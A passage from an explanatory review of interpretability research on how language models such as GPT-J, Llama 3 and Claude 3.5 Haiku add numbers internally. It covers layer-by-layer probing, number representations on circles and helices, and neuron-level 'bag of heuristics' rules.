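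### When the sum becomes readable

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, followed the last position layer by layer in the Instruct version of Llama3-8B, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. The study trained probes for different kinds of information and proposed four stages:

- **Structure of the sum.** Probes could tell whether the first number was larger than the second, smaller or equal. A probe trained on two-digit numbers was almost perfect on four-digit ones by layer 14.
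- **Carries and the total.** Both became much easier to read from about layer 14 to 16, with accuracy near 100 percent by layer 19.
- **Separate digits.** Probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits became reliable only after about layer 28.
- **The answer token.** With the logit lens, the correct token first reached the top rank between layers 23 and 31.

The order of the middle two stages is doubtful. Each probe for the total had to distinguish ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509. These differ only in their units digit, so information about that digit must already be present in some form by layer 19. The digit probes succeeded much later, perhaps because they had a harder task and less data (1,000 problems in all, compared with 400 for each sum).

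The first stage seems to conflict with *All for One*, but both results may hold. If a probe can detect by layer 14 which number is larger, some information about both operands has reached the last position before layer 15. Mamidanna and colleagues showed only that the model can do without this early information, so it may go unused. Yan made no interventions and acknowledges that the probes do not show that the model uses the information they detect or carries digits as people do.

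### A model that adds well and one that does not

Baeumel and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. On additions in which no number exceeded 99, GPT-NeoX-20B got 97 percent right and GPT-2 XL got 8 percent. With numbers up to 520, GPT-NeoX-20B got 79 percent right and GPT-2 XL got zero.

One study applied the logit lens at the last position twice per layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. In GPT-NeoX-20B the two readings differed sharply. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, number tokens held 87 to 99 percent of the probability on average. The first operand was the most likely token after attention in at least one layer for 49 percent of the sums, and the second operand for 45 percent. Neither operand was among the top predictions after any MLP. In GPT-2 XL the two readings were similar, and the operands appeared in both. GPT-2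 XL therefore brings the operands to the last position, so its failure on the sums must come from what happens to them there.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a division of labour between attention and MLPs appears crucial for arithmetic. Their evidence is thin, because it compares two models that differ in size, training data and much else. Stolfo and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by studying one model, Pythia 2.8B, before and after it learned to answer three-number questions. With extra training, its accuracy rose from 0.9 to 39.7 percent, and the share of the MLP effect from the late layers at the last token rose from 13.5 to 24.7 percent.

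Studies of other models also found evidence of the MLP's role in this division of labor. In Llama 3.2-3B, *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that the intermediate result of a longer calculation became the logit lens's top prediction in 63.6 percent of 4,401 prompts. In each of those prompts, it reached the top only after an MLP. In a small transformer trained on modular addition, *Assign and Add* (2026) found that probes failed just before the second layer's MLP and succeeded just after it.

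The division is not strict, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them. Of these 20, eleven mainly carry the operands. Five, most of them in layers 24 to 26, pass on a sum that the MLPs have already formed, and the other four do some of both.

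### Where the layer boundaries differ

| Model and study | Operands reach the last position | Result appears there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (28 layers), Stolfo and colleagues | Layers 11–18 | Strongest at 19–20 | Interventions |
| GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark | Mostly 9–14 | Formed in 14–18, written out in 19–27 | Interventions |
| LLaMA2-7B (32 layers), Zhang and colleagues | 12–17 | From 17 | Interventions, attention patterns |
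| Llama3-8B (32 layers), Mamidanna and colleagues | 15–16 | Clear from about 24 | Interventions for the operands, logit lens for the result |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct (32 layers), Yan | Not tested | Readable by 19, top-ranked from 23–31 | Probes, logit lens |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (44 layers), Baeumel and colleagues | 12–19 | About 35–40 for larger sums | Interventions for the operands, logit lens for the result |

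A difference of one layer between these studies means little, because some number the layers from 0 and others from 1. Larger differences often come from the method. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the logit lens first shows the plus sign reliably at layer 37. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the attention output at layer 14 with its value from the matching subtraction problem, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 percent. Information about the operator had therefore arrived many layers before the final matrix could decode it.

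The same caution applies to their finding that in 64 percent of sums, only one operand ever ranked first in the logit lens output. They suggest that the model treats one number as the argument of a function that transforms the other. But the second operand may be present in a form that the lens misses, as the operator was.

The two estimates of when the result appears in Llama3-8B may differ for a similar reason, since probes can find the sum before it resembles an output token. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments in GPT-J support two such steps, in which the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 form the sum and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Stolfo and colleagues' equal-answer test is also consistent with this. When the operands changed but the result did not, the last-token MLPs with the largest effects were those in layers 14 to 18, which still depend on the separate operands.

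The layer where the answer first becomes readable varies less between models when measured as a fraction of the network's depth. Using probes, Nikankin and colleagues could first read the answer halfway through Llama3-8B, at layer 14 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, at layer 17 of 28 in GPT-J and at layer 39 of 80 in Llama3-70B. The wording of the problem may not shift this point much either. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that the answer became readable around layer 16 of Llama3-8B whether sums were written in symbols, in Python code or as short stories.

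## Adding with numbers stored as positions on circles

Attention heads bring the two operands to the equals sign, and the MLPs there produce the sum. How the MLPs do this depends on how the vectors represent numbers. Studies of several open models found that the vectors store a number such as 17 as a single quantity and also contain the remainders it leaves when divided by numbers such as 2, 5 and 10, with each remainder corresponding to a point on a circle.

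### One number on several circles

A circle with period T has T evenly spaced places for whole numbers, and the number n sits at the angle

θ = 360° × n / T

The angle returns to its starting point every T steps, so it records only the remainder of n after division by T. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) uses 17 as an example:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
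|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 3.6° |

The network stores a point on a circle using two directions of the residual stream, one for cos θ and one for sin θ. Researchers call such a repeating part of a number's representation a Fourier feature, after Joseph Fourier, whose method splits a pattern into waves of different periods.

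The period-100 circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own place, so it would be enough by itself if a network's internal values were exact. But they are imprecise, and 17 lies only 3.6° from 16 and 18 on that circle. On the period-2 circle, 17 lies directly opposite both, which makes it easier to distinguish from them. Goodfire suggests that models keep the three circles with smaller periods for this reason, though it calls the question somewhat open.

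Storing numbers as positions on a straight line has the same weakness as storing them on the large circle. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, and it fit very closely, with an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers by their positions on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time.

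### Rough size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL, which could barely add in Baeumel and colleagues' tests. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with operands up to 260, until it answered 99.74 percent of unseen questions correctly.

They then applied the logit lens to the output of each attention block and each MLP. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raised the logits of numbers close to 108. Some components also raised the logits of numbers with the right remainder. The MLP in layer 33 did this for even numbers, and the one in layer 45 for numbers ending in 8. Nearly all the attention blocks showed repeating patterns like these. Raising numbers around 108 and numbers ending in 8 together singles out 108. In this example, the five strongest waves in the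 final logits were enough to identify the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model needs both kinds of information by removing either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of its components. The table gives the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
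| Short periods (remainders) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The wrong answers fit this division of work. With the long waves removed from the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 while still getting the units digit right, whereas with the short waves removed from attention, it missed by less than 6. The MLPs must also supply some of the remainders, because removing the short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

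Attention contributes more here than in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do nearly all of the computation that forms the sum. GPT-2 XL's extra training on addition may have shaped its mechanism, though Zhou and colleagues found similar periodic outputs in GPT-J and in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, without further training. They also trained the smallest GPT-2 on addition from random weights, and it reached only 54 percent accuracy. When they gave it fixed number vectors from an ordinary pre-trained model, it reached 100 percent in all five runs, so something in those vectors makes addition much easier to learn.

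The vectors in question have strong peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but a peak alone is weak evidence that a model can use the remainders. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. Even the plain counts of how often each number occurs in training text have them. The researchers show why this can mislead by sorting the numbers into T groups according to their remainder:

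(1/T) Σᵣ ‖μᵣ − μ‖² = Φ_T / N

Here μᵣ is the average vector of the numbers with remainder r, μ is the average of all N numbers, and Φ_T is the strength of the signal at period T and its overtones. A strong signal means that the group averages lie far apart. The vectors within each group may still scatter so widely that the groups overlap, and then no linear probe can separate them.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and a similarly sized LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but probes of its number vectors did no better than chance at reading remainders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes of the transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. Probes of published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights were nearly perfect for periods 2, 5 and 10. Probes can therefore read the remainders from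 real language models, though a given model may not use them.

### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that stored numbers only as imprecise positions on a line should mostly miss by small amounts. But for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit.

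Comparisons showed a similar pattern. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit. The model was wrong 6 percent of the time when the units digit differed, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds, so pairs like 121 and 171 were not much easier to compare than pairs like 121 and 122.

They then trained a circular probe for each digit. Given a number's vector h, the probe P for a digit d should return the digit's place on a circle of ten:

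P h ≈ (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered all the digits with an average accuracy of 0.91 in Llama 3 8B and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. The results were similar even though Llama 3 stores 375 as one token and Mistral uses a separate token for each digit. Accuracy typically stayed below 0.2 when the probes had to recover the number's digits in another base. Using a single circle to recover the whole number, up to 2,000, worked less than 1 percent of the time.

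To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn in layer 3. Rotating the tens digit should change 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the digit. In about half the cases, its answer was less than one step of the altered digit away from the intended number. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, so the circles matter, but Levy and Geva accept that the model may also hold the number in other forms.

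This scheme represents the units digit in the same way as the period-10 circle, but its tens-digit circle differs from a period-100 circle. For example, 39 and 40 are 36° apart on the tens-digit circle but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle. A probe could also recover the tens digit from a precise enough period-100 circle, so high probe accuracy doesn't show which of the two a model has.

### The helix and the Clock

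Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the ruler and the circles in one formula. If a point moves round a circle and forward along a line at the same time, it traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. With several circles sharing one line, their model of the vector for a number a is

helix(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

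The angles are in radians, where 2π is a full turn. The matrix C, fitted to the model's vectors, turns these nine values into a vector with 4,096 entries, the size GPT-J uses. Since sin(2πa/2) is 0 for every whole number a, only eight of the nine values vary. The researchers chose periods 2, 5 and 10 because they stood out in GPT-J's vectors. They chose period 100 partly by judgement, based on the decimal system.

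Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a sum and replaced the first operand's vector with the formula's output for a different number. If the formula captures the information that later layers use, the logit of the new correct answer should rise.

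Inserting the real vector for the new number raised that logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the circles without the straight line raised it by 6.83. The nine directions in which GPT-J's vectors vary most, which match the helix in number of dimensions, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula probably isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix directions from the vectors hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

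The helix also worked better than the nine-direction alternative for subtracting 23, but worse when GPT-J had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve x − a = 0. GPT-J's vectors change abruptly at 100, so the experiments provide little evidence about larger operands.

With numbers on circles, adding means adding angles. On the period-10 circle, 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The sum is 15, so 5 is the correct units digit. On the other circles:

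- **Period 2:** 0° + 180° = 180°, so the answer is odd.
- **Period 5:** 72° + 288° = 360°, the position of 0, so the answer is a multiple of 5.
- **Period 100:** 21.6° + 32.4° = 54°, the position of 15.

The residual stream can't do this just by collecting both operands at the equals sign, because adding the vectors for two points on a circle doesn't add their angles. The points for 6 and 9 add up to an arrow at 270°, which is halfway between them, where 7.5 would be. To add the angles x and y, the network needs products of their coordinates:

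cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 6 and 9, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.81, and both sines are −0.59. The first line gives −0.65 − 0.35 = −1, and the second gives −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The point (−1, 0) is at 180°, the correct angle for the sum. This procedure is called the Clock, a name from earlier work on small transformers trained only on modular addition.

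In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b at the last position. At some layers, this helix, described by nine values, was a better substitute for the real vector than the 27 directions of greatest variation. They also found that 4,587 neurons, about 1 percent of the total, were enough for 80 percent accuracy when averages replaced all the others. The input to each of these neurons rises and falls in waves as the operands change, most commonly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Up to layer 18, the inputs depend mainly on the separate operands, and from layer 19 they depend mainly on the sum. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the neurons kept about 75 percent of their performance.

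This is good evidence about the MLPs' inputs and outputs. The calculation between them is a hypothesis, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the products of sines and cosines inside GPT-J, and an MLP could get from one helix to the other in other ways.

GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the account. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. The low answers did not occur mostly when the units digits added up to 10 or more, as they should have if the model was failing to carry. The researchers think the errors arise when the model reads the answer from the finished helix. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly. The logits also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common. Zhou and colleagues found that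 nearly all the errors of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were also multiples of 10. This is weaker support, because a slip in one digit during longhand addition would have the same effect.

The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its operands fit the helix, but the helix for a + b had less influence at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its more elaborate gated MLPs, which multiply two projections of the residual stream, allow other methods. In a blog post on *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni considers it likely that models combine several algorithms.

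### From August to February

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions that don't look like sums, such as what month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 into February, all in one forward pass. Earlier work had found that language models place the months on a separate circle with twelve positions, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round that circle from August.

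With offsets of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the month number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55 percent when the answer fell in a later year. This was an early clue that the model might not be adding by simply moving around a circle, since passing December that way should be no harder than passing any other month.

To find where the inputs combine, Feucht and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to the last position, separately for questions about months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums. Just before the layer 18 MLP, they could swap either the starting month or the offset on its own, and the model changed its answer as predicted. Such swaps worked 93 to 99 percent of the time for months, weekdays and hours, but only about 62 to 64 percent of the time for plain sums, so the inputs are less clearly separated there.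 Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but they could now swap the result. The month circle was missing from the last position when the inputs combined, and probes could find it reliably only from about layers 22 to 25.

The researchers tested whether the result at layer 18 is a number, which the evidence so far doesn't show. They moved it between different kinds of prompt by patching only the small subspaces that the search had found.

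The first experiment inserted the model's result for a sum such as "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months. If the later layers take a number as input, they should turn 14 into February, and they did so about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. For weekdays and hours, the swap succeeded at least 40 percent of the time.

Feucht and colleagues also made the swap in the other direction. They took the result from "six months after August" and inserted it into an unrelated addition prompt, and the model wrote 14, which is 6 plus 8 for August. More than 60 percent of such swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and none gave a month. Two questions whose answer is March produced different numbers if their sums were 3 and 15, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

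The method also worked on questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the right answer is June. Interventions using wrongly answered month questions produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In many of these cases, then, the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month.

The answers that were 100 too high fit well with numbers being stored on circles. The researchers found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at this layer. Since 100 is a multiple of all of them, 14 and 114 occupy the same point on every circle. The sums in month questions never exceed 36, so the model can answer them without recording the hundreds digit.

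### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

In each neuron of Llama's gated MLPs, the two readings combine as follows:

output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

The vectors g and u are the neuron's two reading patterns, d is the vector it writes, and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose d lies largely within the subspace that holds the result. They found 28 for addition, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that MLP. All but one of the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28.

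The researchers then set these neurons to zero, or set all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero:

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | Only these 28 on in this MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, operands 1–100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The last column shows that the 28 neurons do most of what this MLP contributes. It doesn't show that they can add on their own, because the attention heads and the MLPs in the other 31 layers were still working. Reversing the sign of the 28 neurons' activity reduced accuracy on addition to 3 percent, lower than switching them off did.

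The neurons fall into separate groups, one for each of the six periods. As the sum increases, a neuron in the period-5 group rises and falls every five numbers, and it writes in the directions of the period-5 circle. Each group therefore handles its own small addition. The researchers illustrate this with the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00, where the sum is 18 + 4 = 22:

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Sum of the angles | Position reached |
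|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 18 (324°) | 4 (72°) | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

Several neurons can combine to produce the right angle. On the period-5 circle, six neurons each contribute an arrow along a fixed line, and the operands determine its length and whether it is reversed. The arrows add up to one that points roughly at 2. Each neuron alone is a partial rule, much like those Nikankin and colleagues describe. The four circles in the table narrow the sum to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the period-50 circle then separates 22 from the other possible sums below 100.

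The period-2 group has just two neurons, which contribute information about whether the sum is odd or even. The first signals an odd sum when one number is even and the other is odd, and the second signals an even sum when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, the model moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

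By this measure, 17 of the 28 neurons also use their two readings for different inputs on questions about hours. In one period-5 neuron, the first reading responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5. The Clock formula requires multiplying a reading of one number by a reading of the other, so gated MLPs may suit the method better than Kantamneni and Tegmark supposed. But in plain sums all 28 neurons mix both operands in both readings, and the study does not show that they calculate the products of sines and cosines.

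### What the circles do not explain

If the circles alone carried the sum, turning them to a new angle should be enough to change the answer. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for each period on plain sums only, and then used the probes' directions to alter the vector in month, weekday and hour questions:

h_new = h + (α r sin θ′ − s) w_sin + (α r cos θ′ − c) w_cos

Here s and c are the current readings along the directions w_sin and w_cos, r is the point's distance from the centre, and θ′ is the angle of the number the researchers want the model to use. Setting α = 1 would rotate the point to θ′ without changing r.

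On average, the model's answers changed to match the new number, which is strong evidence that the model uses the same circles for all four tasks. But the researchers used α = 10, which puts the point ten times as far from the centre as the model had put it, and the results were still uneven. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The later layers must also use other information, which is why Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

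Some of the missing information is probably about the size of the numbers. When only the 28 neurons remained active in the layer 18 MLP, most of the new errors came from sums with two large operands. The researchers chose the threshold for including a neuron by eye, and it may have excluded some with long periods. Their circles also have no equivalent of the straight line in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix.

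The weekday results require an extra assumption about how the model numbers the days. In the swaps, the sums made sense only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0. Feucht and colleagues chose these alignments after seeing the results and say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. Switching off the neurons reduces accuracy on weekdays, so they are involved, but their role is less certain than in the other tasks.

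Researchers also don't know how the later layers convert 14 into February. The layers can't simply be using a general skill at taking remainders, because Llama-3.1-8B does badly when asked outright for a sum modulo 12, and better when the same calculation is a question about months. The study covers only this model and only steps forward in time, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons would find the month four months before July.

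## Adding with many simple rules in parallel

Each of the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B supplies only part of an answer. Nikankin and colleagues had already found many such neurons in 2024, in four models and for all four basic operations, but they explained differently how the neurons work together. They argue that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely, rather than on an algorithm.

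### Three thousand neurons for each operation

The problems used numbers from 0 to 300, and division kept only the whole part of the result, so 45 ÷ 4 counted as 11. The four models differed widely in accuracy:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
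| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The division scores of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J overstate how well they divide, because about half of the allowed divisions have the answer 0. The researchers traced only correctly answered problems, so the findings for these two older models describe how they solve the minority of problems they get right.

The Llama3-8B circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 but still contained whole MLPs of about 14,000 neurons each. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched neurons one at a time at the equals sign, in the layers where the answer becomes readable. A few neurons had a large effect, but most had almost none. They then kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of these 16 layers, about 1.5 percent, and replaced the others with their averages, and the circuit still reached high faithfulness. This leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation, roughly 45 percent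 of which matter only for that operation.

### What the neurons respond to

To find out what sets a neuron off, the researchers plotted its activity for every pair of operands, and they used the logit lens to see which numbers it favours. They describe five types of rule:

| Type | The neuron responds when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
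| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Subtractions of a number from itself, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | A division has one of a few unrelated results | Divisions that give 4, 5 or 7 |

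Some of these neurons directly make the matching answers more likely. The numbers that the multiples-of-8 neuron boosts most include 192, 384, 288 and 576. Other neurons seem to prepare information for later layers. One neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands, but the numbers it boosts, such as 922, 169 and 33, have no obvious connection to small operands.

A script then matched neurons to rules. Suppose a rule covers k of the possible problems. The script lists those problems, lists the k problems that activate the neuron most, and measures the overlap:

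score = (number of problems on both lists) / k

A score of at least 0.6 counts as a match. For neurons that raise answers directly, the script first multiplies the activity by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. This test matches 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one rule, and many to several.

The 91 percent figure depends on choices the researchers made. They wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons, and they set the threshold using a manual estimate of how many matches were false. They acknowledge that the rule types reflect what people find recognisable, and that the unmatched neurons may follow rules nobody has thought of.

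Naganna and colleagues later applied the same test to the neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition whether the sum appears in symbols, Python code or a short story. On sums in symbols, the most common matches were with rules about digit patterns in the result (808 matches), followed by the result's remainder (596) and range (387). Rules about a single operand's digits had 222 matches. Most of these neurons therefore respond to properties of the answer.

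### How small boosts add up to 158

The following illustration shows how five rules can single out 158. The first belongs to a real neuron, and the other four are invented examples of the same types. Each rule adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it:

| Rule | 158 | 153 | 156 | 148 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
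| Remainder 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **3** | **3** | **3** |

When 158 leads by 1, the answers 153 and 156 are still fairly probable. If ten neurons followed each rule and each added 0.5, the lead would be 5, and 158 would be far more probable than either.

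The table also shows why the effect of damaging one rule depends on which rule it is. Without the rule for 150 to 180, 158 would still be ahead, but without the rule for even numbers, it would tie with 153.

### Switching the rules off

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two ablation experiments. In the first, they took one rule at a time, such as "the first operand is even", and set all the neurons that matched it to zero. They then compared accuracy on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on the problems that fit, and generally fell less on the others.

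The researchers give two reasons why the model still solved most of the matching problems. Some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, so they hadn't contributed to some of these answers. Several unrelated rules also support each answer, so when one is missing, the others can often make up for it.

In the second experiment, the researchers started from a problem, such as 226 − 68, and listed the rules that should apply given its operands and correct result. They then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. Switching off the matching neurons reduced accuracy far more in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in versions of the model saved earlier in training.

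The labels predict which neurons a new problem depends on, which is good evidence that they are meaningful. This is weaker evidence that the model has separate, unrelated rules, because neurons in one organised calculation could also matter most for the answers they favour.

### When the right answer gets too little support

A collection of rules could fail because no rule covers a problem, or because the rules that cover it are too weak. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules matched the problem, so a shortage of rules does not explain the errors. But those neurons' combined contribution to the logit of the correct answer was slightly lower on the wrong ones.

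The difference is small and comes from 100 problems. It also doesn't account for the support that competing numbers receive, which affects the model's answer. In the illustration above, the model would answer 153 instead of 158 if enough neurons wrongly favoured odd results, however strongly the other rules supported 158.

Naganna and colleagues found further evidence that the necessary neurons are present when a model fails. They looked for calculations that Llama-3-8B got right in one format, such as code, but wrong in another, such as symbols. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

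The neurons in the failed runs therefore worked but were in the wrong state. The experiment does not show why. The copied activity already contained the right answer, so it would correct the output even if the original error occurred much earlier, for instance in how the model processed the operands.

### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, answers "calc: 36+59=". They found the same kind of process, with two main paths that run in parallel.

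One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for their combination, which activates another for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path look-up table features, because they connect a pair of inputs to a stored result, much as people remember that 6 + 9 is 15.

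The model then combines the estimate, 92, with the last digit, 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is closest to 92, so it gets the most support. The estimate can be wrong by a few units without affecting the answer, but an estimate of 88 would favour 85, which is 10 too low.

The look-up step is needed because a single simple neuron can't detect every way of making 5 and nothing else. Such a neuron adds a contribution from each operand and responds if the total is high enough. Suppose it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must be high enough to set it off too. The network therefore first needs neurons for particular combinations, and a later layer can then bring together all the combinations with the same sum.

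The Anthropic team checked the graph by suppressing parts of it in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the estimate of about 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units place. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 we would expect by the same reasoning. The experiment is stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of what happens inside them.

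When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A later section discusses the mismatch between this description and the model's internal calculation.

### The same look-up feature in a citation

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, for example, it is active where one period starts at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one will end at minute 45.

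Another text was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Haiku had to predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the graph for this prediction, Lindsey and colleagues found five features that also appeared for ordinary sums, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for those founded in years ending in 0. They replaced the look-up feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

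This is stronger evidence of a reusable component than the graph for 36 + 59 alone. If the model had simply memorised the date of this volume, we would not expect it to change the date to 1998. Researchers still do not know how Haiku detects that a citation requires addition, or how it selects the numbers to add.

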